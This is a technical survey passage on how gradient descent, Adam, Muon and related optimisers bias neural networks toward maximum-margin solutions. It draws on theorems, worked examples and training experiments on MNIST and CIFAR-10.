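Starting the second pair at 0.01 instead of 0 makes the limit optimal, but training takes an extremely long time to get near it. Under gradient flow, β_2 is always 0.0001 times β_1², so it doesn't overtake β_1 until both reach 10,000 and the margin is 30,000. At a margin of 20, the exponential loss is already about 2 × 10^−9, but β is still (19.9, 0.04) and the normalised margin is 0.501, compared with its limit of 1.

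Gunasekar and colleagues showed that in a diagonal network with L layers, the predictor with the smallest sum of squared weights minimises the sum of |β_i|^(2/L), so greater depth favours using few features even more strongly. For linear convolutional networks with filters as wide as the input, the same sum applies to the predictor's Fourier coefficients, the strengths of the waves that add up to it. These results describe the global optimum, so they don't necessarily apply if training ends at another KKT point. With three layers, one example at (1, 1) and all weights starting at 1, a diagonal network tends to β = (0.5, 0.5), where the squared weights sum to 3.78, although they would sum to only 3 for the predictor (1, 0).

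### Infinitely wide two-layer networks

Chizat and Bach (2020) prove the strongest positive result for nonlinear networks in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*. They show that, in the limit of infinitely many hidden neurons and under certain conditions, gradient flow tends to the function with the largest margin for its norm.

A network with infinitely many neurons can be described by how much weight it has in each direction, with each neuron counted in proportion to its squared length. The outputs and the neurons' total squared length are both linear in these amounts, so the maximum-margin problem is convex, as it is for a linear classifier. The corresponding measure of a function's size is called the variation norm.

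The theorem requires the starting weights to include neurons in every direction. Convexity alone isn't enough, because training moves and lengthens individual neurons but can't add weight in a direction that has none. In the two-neuron example, suppose a wide network is close to the poor solution, in which neurons pointing along (0, 1) fit both inputs. Both inputs then have weight r in the gradient, and those neurons grow at a relative rate of 0.5r. A small neuron pointing at just one of the inputs, with a positive output weight of matching size, grows at a relative rate of 1.03r. It eventually overtakes the others, so the network can't stay near the poor solution.

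The theorem has several other conditions:

- Doubling a neuron's weights must multiply its output by four, as happens when both layers are trained.
- The neuron's output must be a smooth function of its weights. Squared ReLU qualifies, and a separate theorem covers ordinary ReLU.
- The direction of the network and the relative weights of the examples in the gradient must both converge. Chizat and Bach assume this and leave its proof as an open question.

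If training changes only the output layer, the limit is a different classifier that maximises the margin in another norm. This classifier is a kernel support vector machine, a linear separator built on fixed nonlinear features, and standard convex methods can find it. Maximising the margin in the variation norm is also a convex problem, but Chizat (2021) notes in slides that no efficient algorithm for it is known.

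The theorem is unlikely to translate easily into a guarantee for networks of practical size. It gives no bound on training time and no number of neurons that would be enough. A wide enough finite network follows the infinite one closely over any fixed period, but the available bounds on the difference grow exponentially with time, and the maximum margin appears only as time goes to infinity.

### One-dimensional inputs

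A two-layer ReLU network with a single input feature computes a function whose graph is made of straight pieces joined at kinks. *Minimal-Norm Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Classification* (Drabik, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) works out every optimal solution for such networks with biases. It also studies networks with a free skip connection, an extra term a_0 x + b_0 whose parameters don't count towards the norm.

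They prove that with the skip connection, every KKT point is a global optimum, and no wider network can do better. The result requires the labels to change at least three times from left to right. If the hidden biases count towards the norm, it also requires the first two runs of equal labels to lie left of zero and the last two to lie right of it.

Without the skip connection, a KKT point can be far from optimal. In one example, the inputs −2, −1, 1 and 2 have labels +1, −1, +1 and −1. The objective is half the sum of the squared weights, excluding biases. When a neuron's two weights have equal magnitude, its contribution to the objective is the size of the change in slope at its kink.

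The best function has a slope of −2 up to x = −1, 1 between x = −1 and x = 1, and −2 after that. The slope changes by 3 at each kink, so the total change is 6. But the network also has KKT points with totals of 11 and 7. One of those with a total of 11 computes the same function between −3 and 3, but has two extra kinks at the ends of that range. Each extra kink changes the slope by 2.5, which adds 5 to the total.

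These kinks don't affect any training example, but they change some predictions. The output starts to fall to the left of −3 and is negative to the left of −9, where the optimal function still predicts +1. Drabik and colleagues report that the solutions with a cost of 11 are local minima, so no small change to the weights lowers the cost.

The skip connection removes the trap. A neuron whose kink lies outside the data contributes a straight line over the training inputs. The skip connection can take over that line without adding to the quantity being minimised, so the network can steadily shrink the neuron without changing any training margin. The minimum of that quantity is still 6.

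#### What this means for training

Drabik and colleagues extend the result to logistic loss with weak weight decay. With the skip connection, any stationary point of the penalised loss that classifies all the training examples correctly is a global minimum. For the four-point example, their proof covers penalties up to λ = 0.0038 when the biases are free.

They tested this by training networks of several widths with the Adam optimiser on random one-dimensional datasets, using 60 random starts for each setting. Among the runs that classified every training example correctly, those with a skip connection consistently reached the global minimum or came close to it. Without a skip connection, the best runs reached the global minimum, but the average run usually ended well above it.

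The theorem doesn't directly cover training without weight decay, because neither Lyu and Li's theorem nor Cai and colleagues' result on KKT points applies to ReLU networks with skip connections.

Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data*, do prove a result without weight decay, for an even smaller network. The inputs are −1, 0 and 1, with labels +1, −1 and +1, and the output is

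ReLU(wx + b) + ReLU(−wx + b) + g

If |w| stays larger than |b|, gradient descent with a constant step size tends to the direction in which |w|, b and g are in the ratio 2 : 0 : −1. This is the global optimum, with the boundaries at −1/2 and 1/2, halfway between the classes. The proof works because the margin constraints are convex in |w|, b and g. If b starts at or below −|w|, the network never learns and the total loss stays at 1.91 or more, because each neuron is either inactive or exactly at its kink on each of the three inputs.

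### Deep, wide networks on real data

No theorem yet determines whether a deep ReLU network trained on real data tends to a global optimum, a local one or neither. The failures that Vardi and colleagues found don't show that large networks usually end at a poor margin. All their counterexamples except the two-neuron one use specially chosen starting weights, and they don't establish how likely random starts are to behave the same way. Several depend on a neuron whose weights never change or on an exact symmetry between weights, and neither has to persist in a large, randomly initialised network.

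The positive results don't fill the gap either. Chizat and Bach's proof relies on a property specific to neurons whose output scales with the square of their weights, so it doesn't directly apply to deeper networks. Drabik and colleagues leave inputs with more than one feature and networks with more layers to future work. They also don't know which of the suboptimal KKT points gradient descent tends to converge to when there is no skip connection. Changing the optimiser doesn't avoid the difficulty, since *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* also states its results in terms of KKT points.

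Experiments can answer only part of the question. If two runs of the same network on the same data approach different normalised margins, the smaller one can't be the largest possible. But if every run approaches the same value, a larger margin may still exist. Drabik and colleagues could measure exactly how far the margin fell short of the largest one because their one-dimensional problem can be rewritten as a convex problem that a computer can solve. For a deep network, nobody has a practical way to calculate the largest margin.

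## How the optimiser changes which margin grows

The theorems so far concern gradient descent and use a margin normalised by the Euclidean length of the parameters. But developers train most large language models with other optimisers, such as Adam and Muon. These can increase a different margin, normalised by another measure of the parameters' size.

### One example, three separators

A norm is a measure of size that doubles when every parameter doubles. The Euclidean norm is the length used so far. The largest-coordinate norm, or max-norm, is the largest absolute value of any parameter. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the greatest length the matrix can give to a vector of length 1. Dividing the smallest margin by each of these norms gives the Euclidean, largest-coordinate and spectral margins.

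Suppose the inputs are 2 by 2 grids of numbers, and a linear classifier has one weight for each position. The only training example has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) and the label +1. The table compares three classifiers.

| Rows of the weight matrix | Margin | Euclidean margin | Spectral margin | Largest-coordinate margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), (1, 2) | 10 | 3.16 | 3.33 | 5 |
| (1, 0), (0, 1) | 4 | 2.83 | 4 | 4 |
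| (1, 1), (1, 1) | 6 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The first classifier maximises the Euclidean margin, the second the spectral margin and the third the largest-coordinate margin. They can classify new inputs differently. On an input with rows (3, −4) and (0, 0), the first outputs 2, the second 3 and the third −1.

Starting from zero, three optimisers each move in a straight line towards a different one of these three classifiers. The negative gradient is a multiple of the example, so gradient descent moves along the first. Sign descent keeps only the sign of each entry in the gradient, so it raises all four weights equally and moves along the third. Spectral descent splits the gradient matrix into its singular components and gives them all the same strength. Here the components have strengths in the ratio 3 to 1, and making them equal gives a multiple of the second classifier. In its idealised form, Muon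 is spectral descent applied to a running average of the gradients.

### Steepest descent in any norm

All three methods are forms of steepest descent, which takes the step that lowers the loss fastest among all steps of a given size. The norm determines how step size is measured. If the norm is the sum of absolute values, steepest descent becomes coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time and is closely related to boosting.

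For linear classifiers, Gunasekar and colleagues showed that steepest descent with respect to a norm maximises the margin measured in that norm. With the exponential loss and infinitely small steps, the argument is short. Let γ be the largest normalised margin in the chosen norm, and let the weights start at zero and move at speed 1 in that norm.

1. Some separator of norm 1 gives every example a margin of at least γ. Moving in its direction would lower the total loss S at a rate of at least γS.
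2. Steepest descent lowers the loss at least as fast. S starts at N, so at time t it is at most Ne^(−γt), and the smallest margin is at least γt − log N.
3. The norm of the weights is at most t, so the normalised margin is at least γ − (log N)/t. It can't exceed γ, so it tends to γ.

Fan and colleagues extend this to softmax cross-entropy with any number of classes and to steps of finite size. Their proof tracks the average error probability instead of S, because the average controls both the slope and the curvature of cross-entropy. With steps that shrink like 1/√t, the margin's shortfall is at most of order (log t)/√t. The result covers all three norms in the table, and the rate doesn't depend on the number of classes.

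Convergence of the margin doesn't always determine the classifier. For the earlier pair of examples at (1, 0) and (0, 2), the weights (1, c) maximise the largest-coordinate margin for every c between 0.5 and 1. Braun, Hashimoto and Imaizumi (2026) point out in *Overfitting of Spectral Gradient Descent* that the spectral problem can also have many solutions. The one that training selects affects the test error.

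### Steepest descent in homogeneous networks

In *Flavors of Margin*, Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues (2024) extend Lyu and Li's theorem from gradient flow to steepest descent in any norm, again with infinitely small steps. Once the total exponential loss S is below 1, the smoothed margin log(1/S)/‖θ‖^D never decreases, where ‖θ‖ is now measured in the optimiser's norm.

Lyu and Li split the velocity into perpendicular parts, which only works for the Euclidean norm. The more general proof uses g, the fastest rate at which a move of speed 1 can lower the loss. Steepest flow moves at speed g, so S falls at rate g² and ‖θ‖ grows at a rate of at most g. Moving along θ itself can't beat the steepest direction, so Euler's identity gives

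g‖θ‖ ≥ D S log(1/S)

As in Lyu and Li's proof, the relative growth rate of log(1/S) is therefore at least D times that of ‖θ‖, so the smoothed margin can't fall.

Tsilivis and colleagues also prove that every limit direction is a KKT point of the maximum-margin problem in the optimiser's norm. As with gradient descent, a KKT point may not have the largest margin.

When idealised Muon trains several weight matrices at once, its norm is the largest of their spectral norms. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* proves that Muon's running average of gradients doesn't change the preferred margin if the network is smooth, the learning rate decays fast enough and the direction of the parameters converges to one with a positive margin.

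Practitioners often use Muon for the weight matrices and Adam for everything else. For this combination, the paper finds that the relevant norm is the larger of two quantities: the largest-coordinate norm of Adam's parameters, and the spectral norm of Muon's matrices multiplied by the ratio of Adam's learning rate to Muon's. Changing one learning rate therefore changes which margin training favours.

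### Muon as implemented

The exact spectral step takes a lot of computation, so practical Muon approximates it. It divides the gradient matrix by its Euclidean norm plus a small constant ε, typically 10^−7, and then applies a polynomial five times to push the singular values towards 1. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026) prove in *From Spectral to Frobenius* that with these changes Muon selects the Euclidean maximum-margin separator for two-class linear classification.

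The constant ε causes the switch. As training drives the gradient far below ε, the scaled matrix becomes tiny. Near zero the polynomial is almost a straight line, so it multiplies every singular value by nearly the same factor and no longer equalises them. The step is then close to an ordinary gradient step. The differences between the two kinds of step add up to a finite total, while the weights grow without limit, so the weights end up pointing in the same direction under both methods.

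Removing ε alone doesn't fix the problem. For a single example with rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), the Euclidean separator has diagonal weights in the ratio 2 to 1, and the spectral separator has equal diagonal weights. Muon's standard polynomial, applied five times without ε, gives a ratio between 0.56 and 0.75, which matches neither. Wu and colleagues can recover the spectral margin by using a cubic polynomial instead, if the number of applications grows with the logarithm of the step number. Their schedule uses 69 applications at step one million.

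This result applies to the end of very long training. For logistic loss without momentum, the theorem also requires a learning rate below about 8 × 10^−10 at the standard settings when the inputs have length 1. The paper's simulations used exponential loss and much larger steps, but the weights still turned towards the Euclidean separator, and did so earlier when ε was larger.

### Adam and its stability constant

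Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter: m, of its gradient, and v, of its squared gradient. Its step is

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η m / (√v + ε)

Each step multiplies the old values of the averages by β_1 and β_2, which commonly default to 0.9 and 0.999. The constant ε, usually 10^−8, prevents division by zero.

If the gradient g changes slowly, m is close to g and √v is close to |g|. As long as |g| is much larger than ε, the step is about −η·sign(g), as in sign descent. Once |g| is much smaller than ε, the step is about −ηg/ε, which is gradient descent with a very large learning rate, η/ε.

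The earliest results cover the case where ε eventually dominates √v. Wang and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in this case, a version of Adam that does not average the gradient in the numerator favours the Euclidean margin in homogeneous networks.

Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*, set ε to zero, arguing that practical training rarely runs long enough for ε to matter. They proved that Adam then maximises the largest-coordinate margin of a two-class linear classifier if the learning rate decays to zero but its sum is infinite. With a learning rate proportional to t^(−2/3), the margin falls short of its maximum by at most order (log t)/t^(1/3), compared with 1/log t for gradient descent with a fixed step. Fan and colleagues proved that Adam maximises the same margin at the same rate for more than two classes.

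These results can both describe a single training run at different times. Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, calculate how long the change takes when ε is small but positive. For a learning rate proportional to t^(−a), with a between 1/3 and 1, Adam's steps start to resemble gradient descent after a number of steps of order

(log(1/ε))^(1/(1−a))

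At that point, the classifier still nearly maximises the largest-coordinate margin. If a target Euclidean margin is higher than that of any classifier with the best largest-coordinate margin, the number of steps needed to reach it grows like a power of 1/ε. For a = 1/2, reducing ε from 10^−8 to 10^−16 multiplies the number of steps to the earlier point by about four, but roughly squares the number needed to reach the target Euclidean margin.

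The second change takes so long because the weights have already grown to a size of order log(1/ε), so changing their direction requires a movement of similar size. By then Adam behaves like gradient descent, and the distance it travels grows only with the logarithm of the summed learning rates. If the learning rate decays like 1/t, that sum grows only like log t, and the change takes a time exponential in a power of 1/ε.

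Tsilivis and colleagues observed both phases in a two-layer network trained to distinguish two MNIST digits. Adam first raised the largest-coordinate margin, then slowly lowered it as the Euclidean margin began to rise. The second phase appeared only after the loss had fallen below 10^−7, long after the accuracy had stopped changing.

### Deeper networks and the learning-rate schedule

*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon*, published in February 2026, extended the largest-coordinate result to smooth homogeneous networks. With ε set to zero, the limit direction is a KKT point of the largest-coordinate maximum-margin problem. The theorem requires that the direction converge and that the learning rate decay faster than t^(1/D − 1), which is t^(−2/3) for a three-layer network with D = 3.

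The paper also reports results for two-layer networks trained to tell even digits from odd ones in 2,048 MNIST images, with a learning rate proportional to t^(−0.8). Gradient descent with normalised steps reached the highest Euclidean margin, and Muon the highest spectral margin. Signum, which is sign descent with momentum, reached the highest largest-coordinate margin, followed by Adam.

Many practical learning rates decay more slowly, or not at all. Gronich and Vardi show in *Watch Your Step* (November 2026) that this changes which margin grows. They consider learning rates proportional to t^α, where α = 0 is a constant rate and negative values mean decay.

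| D | Largest-coordinate preference if α is below | No path-independent norm preference if α is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.67 | −0.17 |
| 10 | −0.9 | −0.4 |

At a constant learning rate, Adam therefore has no fixed bias toward any one margin once D is above 2. Between the two thresholds, Gronich and Vardi prove a bias toward the largest-coordinate margin only under the assumption that the gradient's direction converges to a limit with no zero entries.

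#### Where the thresholds come from

A rough calculation explains both thresholds. If Adam takes full-size steps, the parameters grow like t^(1+α) and the margins like t^(D(1+α)). When D(1+α) is below 1, the margins change less and less per step. The gradient then barely changes over the steps that Adam averages, so Adam behaves like sign descent. Rearranging D(1+α) < 1 gives the first threshold, α < 1/D − 1.

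Because v keeps a fraction β_2 of its old value at every step, √v can't fall by more than a factor of √β_2 per step. If the gradient falls faster than that, m/√v shrinks and Adam's progress slows until the gradient and √v fall at the same rate. To leading order, the loss then falls like β_2^(t/2), whatever the learning rate. At β_2 = 0.999, it falls by a factor of e about every 2,000 steps.

The margins now grow in proportion to t, so the parameters grow like t^(1/D) and the steps have size t^(1/D − 1). Since each step is η times m/√v, this ratio must shrink like t^(1/D − 1 − α).

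The ratio v/β_2^t is proportional to the sum of g_s²/β_2^s over past steps s. Each new gradient increases this sum by a fraction of about (m/√v)². These fractions have a finite total if α > 1/D − 1/2, which is the second threshold. Above it, the sum for each parameter j converges to a finite number ω_j, and early gradients make a lasting contribution to that number.

From then on, Adam acts like gradient descent with momentum and a separate learning rate for each parameter, proportional to 1/√ω_j. The relative rates no longer change. Gronich and Vardi prove that every limit direction is then a KKT point of

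minimise the sum over j of √ω_j θ_j² subject to a margin of at least 1 on every example

This is a weighted Euclidean norm whose weights depend on the path training took. The sum leaves out any parameter whose gradient was always zero.

#### How history affects the result

Suppose a deep linear network with one neuron per layer and two input features is trained on the examples (2, 1) and (100, 0), both labelled +1. The second example can give the first feature's weight very large gradients early on. That example's margin soon becomes so large that it no longer matters, but v still reflects those gradients.

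Suppose the early gradients make ω 100 times as large for the first feature's weight as for the second's. The first weight then has a tenth of the second's learning rate for the rest of training. The two weights end in the ratio 1 to 5, whereas the Euclidean problem would give 2 to 1 and the largest-coordinate problem 1 to 1. A different starting point would change the early gradients and therefore the final ratio.

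Gronich and Vardi use examples like these to show that changing only the starting weights can make Adam converge to any of a continuous range of directions. They prove that, for a linear network of any width, the only convex function of the parameters that Adam could be minimising in every run is a constant. This rules out every norm, but in wider networks Adam could still be minimising a non-convex function. The impossibility proofs cover only linear networks, although the weighted-margin theorem applies to ReLU networks too.

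They tested the predictions on three-layer ReLU networks trained on 1,024 MNIST images. With ε set to zero, the loss fell at close to the predicted rate for every schedule from t^(−0.5) to a constant. The largest-coordinate margin was highest for t^(−0.7), the only schedule below the first threshold, and was small and falling for the constant schedule.

### AdamW

AdamW is Adam with weight decay applied directly to the parameters, so each step also subtracts ηλθ, where λ sets the strength of the decay. A parameter θ_j stops growing when the decay cancels the Adam update, which happens when λ|θ_j| equals |m_j|/√v_j. If that ratio is at most 1, as it is in sign descent, no parameter settles above 1/λ in absolute value, which is 100 for λ = 0.01.

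Xie and Li proved that if AdamW without a stability constant converges, it converges to a KKT point of the problem of minimising the training loss with a limit on the size of the largest parameter. Zhang and colleagues describe this result in their 2024 paper on Adam. Because the parameters stay bounded, the margins can't grow without limit, and examples with larger margins keep some influence on the result. AdamW with a fixed weight decay λ therefore doesn't solve a maximum-margin problem.

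For a linear classifier, shrinking λ loosens the limit on the weights. By the same reasoning as for vanishing weight decay, the largest-coordinate margin of the lowest-loss classifier within that limit then approaches the maximum. In a network, a KKT point may not have the lowest loss, and reaching one can take a long time. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.01, weight decay removes a hundred-thousandth of each parameter per step, so it needs on the order of 100,000 steps to take full effect.

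### Applying gradient-descent theorems to practical training

A theorem about the Euclidean margin doesn't automatically apply to a network trained with Adam, even if the network is homogeneous and fits its training data. With a positive ε, Adam should eventually favour the Euclidean margin again, but training may end long before then. Gronich and Vardi also trained their three-layer networks with ε = 10^−8 and ordinary starting weights, for up to a million steps or until the loss reached 10^−10. For most of training, the margins were similar to those with ε = 0. The Euclidean margin rose late in training, but the differences in largest-coordinate margin between the schedules persisted to the end.

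The Adam theorems above use the full gradient, and their conclusions may not hold for small batches. In *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data*, Baek, Song and Yun (2025) construct datasets on which Adam, processing one example at a time, converges to the Euclidean maximum-margin classifier, even though full-batch Adam favours the largest-coordinate margin. On other datasets, the norm that per-sample Adam favours depends on the data. Signum favours the largest-coordinate margin at every batch size, so results about sign descent don't necessarily hold for Adam.

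The choice of norm also matters for privacy. Researchers have reconstructed training examples from networks trained with gradient descent, using the equations that the parameters satisfy at a Euclidean KKT point. For a deep network trained with Adam at a constant learning rate, the corresponding equations contain the numbers ω_j, which can't be determined from the final parameters alone. Gronich and Vardi leave open whether training examples could still be reconstructed in this case.

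## Margins measured in trained networks

The maximum-margin theorems describe the limit as training time goes to infinity, but real training is finite. In experiments that ran far longer than usual, the normalised margin kept growing long after the network had fitted its training data. Ordinary training often ends before the theorems' conditions hold, and rounding error can stall the margin's growth even if training continues.

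### A long run on CIFAR-10

Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs (passes through the training images). They used SGD with momentum, a constant learning rate and no weight decay.

| Epoch | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error | Norm of last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% | 13.6 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 1.2% | 0.55 | 10.4% | 16.5 |
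| 200 | 0.02 | 0.6% | 0.77 | 11.1% | 19.6 |
| 400 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% | 20.3 |
| 2,000 | 0.0001 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.92% | 25.9 |
| 4,000 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% | 27.5 |

The validation loss more than doubled while the validation error fell, as in the linear example. The norm of the last layer grew roughly like the logarithm of training time, rising by 6.7 between epochs 50 and 400 and by 7.2 between epochs 400 and 4,000.

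The run is weaker evidence about what happens after the training error reaches zero. Validation error fell by 3.5 points, 3.3 of them by epoch 400, when the network still misclassified about 35 of the 50,000 training images. The remaining 0.2-point fall is smaller than the 0.7-point rise between epochs 100 and 200, so it could be noise.

Soudry and colleagues did not measure the normalised margin. They suggest only that "some sort of margin might be gradually improving". The run also ended before Lyu and Li's theorem would apply. The theorem requires a total training loss below log 2 (about 0.69), but the run's final average loss of 0.00003 over 50,000 images gives a total of 1.5.

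### Normalised margins on MNIST

Lyu and Li measured the normalised margin in a four-layer convolutional network trained on MNIST. They normalised the margin by dividing it by the product of the layers' norms. They trained one version with biases and one with biases in the first layer only, which keeps the output homogeneous in the parameters. They trained both with SGD without momentum, on batches of 100 images.

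At a constant learning rate of 0.01, both networks fitted the training set after about 100 epochs. The normalised margin then rose slowly, to about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs.

The growth is slow because the gradient shrinks with the loss. To compensate, Lyu and Li set the learning rate to α divided by the previous epoch's average loss. If an epoch lowered the loss, they multiplied α by 1.149 for the next one. Otherwise they divided α by 1.072 and tried again. With this schedule the networks fitted the data in about 20 epochs, and the margin reached about 0.0012 after 10,000 epochs, more than six times its value at the constant rate. The table shows results for the homogeneous network.

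| Epoch | Average training loss | Normalised margin |
|---|---|---|
| 38 | 10^−10 | 0.000057 |
| 75 | 10^−15 | 0.000095 |
| 107 | 10^−20 | 0.00013 |
| 935 | 10^−120 | 0.00046 |
| 10,000 | 10^−882 | 0.00118 |

Larger weights explain only part of the growth in the raw margin, because the normalised margin also grew, by a factor of 21. The losses imply that the smallest raw margin rose from between 12 and 25 at epoch 38 to above 2,000 at the end, an increase of at least roughly 80-fold.

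The normalised margin was still rising when the run ended, so the experiment doesn't show where it would settle, or whether that value would be the largest possible. Training with a constant learning rate could not have reached this run's loss of 10^−882 in practice, because the loss would fall roughly as 1/t and need well over 10^800 steps.

Lyu and Li saw the same upward trend in a larger network, a modified VGGNet-16 trained on CIFAR-10. In both experiments the margin also rose in the versions with biases, which their theorem doesn't cover.

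#### Computing a loss of 10^−882

The smallest positive number that 64-bit arithmetic can represent is about 5 × 10^−324, so a loss of 10^−882 would normally round to zero. To avoid this, Lyu and Li stored F, the logarithm of the previous epoch's loss, and computed the current loss divided by e^F, which stays close to 1. Multiplying the learning rate by e^F then gives the same step as before. When every margin in a batch was above 30, they replaced log(1 + x) with x, because the two are almost exactly equal when x is that small.

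#### More recent measurements

*Position* (Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026), an essay on research methods, lists margin growth after training error reaches zero as one of the predictions that experiments on modern networks can test. The test it cites is still Lyu and Li's, which measured the margin of the whole network, whereas the essay states the prediction for the margin in the features of the second-to-last layer. Gronich and Vardi (2026) also measured the margin in networks trained with Adam, but on only 1,024 MNIST images.

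### How rounding stalls the margin

Standard software would have stopped the MNIST run almost immediately, because when it rounds the correct class's probability to 1, the gradient no longer raises that class's score.

Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse. Barron and colleagues give a 32-bit limit of 16.6 and a 64-bit limit of 36.7. At the 64-bit limit, the loss on an example is about 10^−16. In the MNIST table, nearly every training image is past the 32-bit limit by epoch 38 and the 64-bit limit by epoch 107.

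Prieto and colleagues counted collapsed examples in a small network that learned addition modulo 113 without weight decay. Test accuracy stopped improving when collapse began, which was earlier in 32-bit than in 64-bit arithmetic, and earlier with smaller training sets, which the network fits more easily. To check that collapse was the cause, they deliberately set the correct class's gradient to zero, and learning stopped in much the same way. They argue that collapse can also end the margin growth that Lyu and Li describe, although they tracked accuracy, not margins.

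#### Weights that grow without raising the margin

The weights keep moving after collapse because the rival classes' gradients are still positive. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) work out how these gradients affect the last layer in *Grokking or Glitching?*. In exact arithmetic, the gradients of an example's scores add up to zero, so the average of the classes' weight vectors never moves. After collapse the sum is positive, and the average weight vector drifts in the direction opposite to the average feature vector (the features are the outputs of the last hidden layer).

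The drift in the weights pushes the features in the opposite direction, and the two drifts speed each other up. Under simplifying assumptions, Liu and colleagues prove that both averages grow exponentially. Adding the same vector to every class's weights changes all the scores equally, so this drift doesn't raise any margin. It lengthens the weights, which on its own lowers the normalised margin.

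Liu and colleagues suggest this is one reason parameter norms in practice often grow much faster than the logarithmic rate in the theorems. The drift can also end in a sudden jump in the loss. Converting only the scores to 64-bit numbers before computing the loss removed these jumps.

Higher precision may only postpone the problem. Van den Beemt, van Laarhoven and Loog (2026, *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking*) trained a ResNet18 without normalisation layers on CIFAR-10 for a million steps. Collapse still occurred in 64-bit arithmetic, though later than in 32-bit. They attribute this to the skip connections, which make the scores grow very quickly with depth. In a four-layer network trained on 1,000 MNIST images, however, 64-bit arithmetic prevented most of the collapse.

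### Class weights and early stopping

Evidence that stopping time matters also comes from training on classes of unequal size. Practitioners often multiply the loss on rare classes by a larger weight, so that common classes don't dominate the gradient. On separable data, this doesn't change the direction that a linear classifier eventually approaches. At large margins, multiplying an example's loss by ω gives

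ωe^(−m) = e^(−(m − log ω))

The weight therefore has the same effect as subtracting log ω from the margin. Because log ω is fixed, it matters less as the margin grows.

In the linear example with points at (1, 0) and (0, 2), multiplying the loss on the second point by 10 changes w_2 from ½ log(1 + 4t) to ½ log(1 + 40t). The table compares the ratio w_2/w_1, which determines the boundary.

| Time t | Ratio without the weight | Ratio with the weight |
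|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.77 | 1.25 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Limit | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The weight has a large effect at t = 10 but none in the limit. Class weights also leave a network's maximum-margin problem unchanged, but that problem can have several KKT points, and the weights might change which one training approaches.

*Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) reports the early effect in a small convolutional network trained with Adam on four MNIST digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. With ordinary cross-entropy, the network separated the two common digits from each other by step 40 and the common digits from the rare ones by step 150. It didn't separate the two rare digits from each other until step 183, after about 50 passes through the data. When the loss was weighted in inverse proportion to class size, the network had learned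 all these distinctions by about step 70.

The weights also made accuracy on rare digits in the test set improve much earlier. The choice of digits affected the timing, since 0 and 1 are easier to tell apart than 2 and 3, but the weights sped up learning of the rare digits in every combination tried.

To explain the order of learning, Zhao and Thrampoulidis analyse a simplified model with squared loss. If common classes have R times as many examples as rare ones, the delay between learning the first and last distinctions is √R − 1 times the time needed to learn the first, or 2.2 times for R = 10. Weights proportional to 1/√(class size) reduce this ratio to 0.13 for R = 10 and keep it below 0.42 for any R. The model explains why stopping early helps, but it doesn't cover margin growth, because squared loss has a finite target.

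An adjustment has to multiply the margin m to have a lasting effect. For instance, if the loss on a rare example is e^(−m/2) instead of e^(−m), the limiting problem requires a margin of at least 2 on that example and 1 on the others. Zhao and Thrampoulidis credit Kini and colleagues with showing that adjusting the scores works in overparameterised models where weighting the loss does not.

### Neural collapse

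Late in training, the last layer of a network often settles into a symmetric pattern. Papyan and colleagues reported this in 2020 and called it neural collapse, which is unrelated to softmax collapse. *An Unconstrained Layer-Peeled Perspective on Neural Collapse* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes four parts of the pattern.

1. The features of all training examples in a class converge to their class mean.
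2. Measured from the overall mean, the class means become equally long and equally far apart in angle, with a cosine of −1/(K − 1) between any two. The angle is 120° for three classes and about 96° for ten.
3. Each class's weight vector points in the same direction as its class mean.
4. The network predicts the class whose mean is nearest to the example's features.

To connect this pattern to the maximum margin, Ji and colleagues drop the earlier layers and treat every example's features as parameters that training can set freely. Let W contain the class weights and H the features, with n examples in each of K classes. They prove that

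smallest margin ≤ (‖W‖² + ‖H‖²) / (2(K − 1)√n)

Equality holds only under neural collapse with ‖W‖ = ‖H‖. In this model, neural collapse therefore has the largest possible normalised margin.

Suppose there are three classes with one example each, and each class's weight vector equals its example's feature vector and has length 1. If the three directions are 120° apart, the correct score is 1 and the rival scores are −0.5, so the margin is 1.5. If the directions are at right angles, the rival scores are 0 and the margin is 1. Dividing by the total squared norm, which is 6 in both cases, gives normalised margins of 0.25 and 0.167.

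As in Lyu and Li's theorem, gradient flow approaches a KKT point of this maximum-margin problem. The problem isn't convex, and Ji and colleagues give an example in which gradient flow gets stuck at a poor KKT point. But they prove that every KKT point except the global optimum is a saddle, where moving in some direction improves the objective, so gradient descent can generally escape.

This conclusion is stronger than the one Lyu and Li's theorem gives for actual networks, but it depends on free features and equally large classes. In a real network, examples share the weights of the earlier layers, so training can't move one example's features without affecting others. *Imbalance Trouble* (2022) studies the same problem with classes of unequal size and notes that the direction that gradient descent approaches need not be a global optimum.

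The features are free variables, so the model has no inputs, and random labels would have exactly the same optimum as correct ones. Neural collapse shows that the training examples are well arranged in the last layer, but not where the features of a new example will fall.

### When the margins stay finite

Common training methods keep the loss from pushing margins to infinity. The simplest is weight decay, which generally leads to the maximum-margin solution only as the penalty's strength approaches zero.

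Barron and colleagues measured how far margins grow under AdamW in a one-layer transformer that learned addition modulo 31. When the gradient g of a parameter θ_j is much smaller than the stability constant ε, the Adam step is proportional to g/ε. This step balances the weight decay λθ_j when |g| is about ελ|θ_j|. Since gradients shrink like e^(−m), the soft margin m should level off near log(1/ε). The table gives the results for λ = 1.

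| ε | log(1/ε) | Soft margin, corrected formula | Soft margin, standard formula |
|---|---|---|---|
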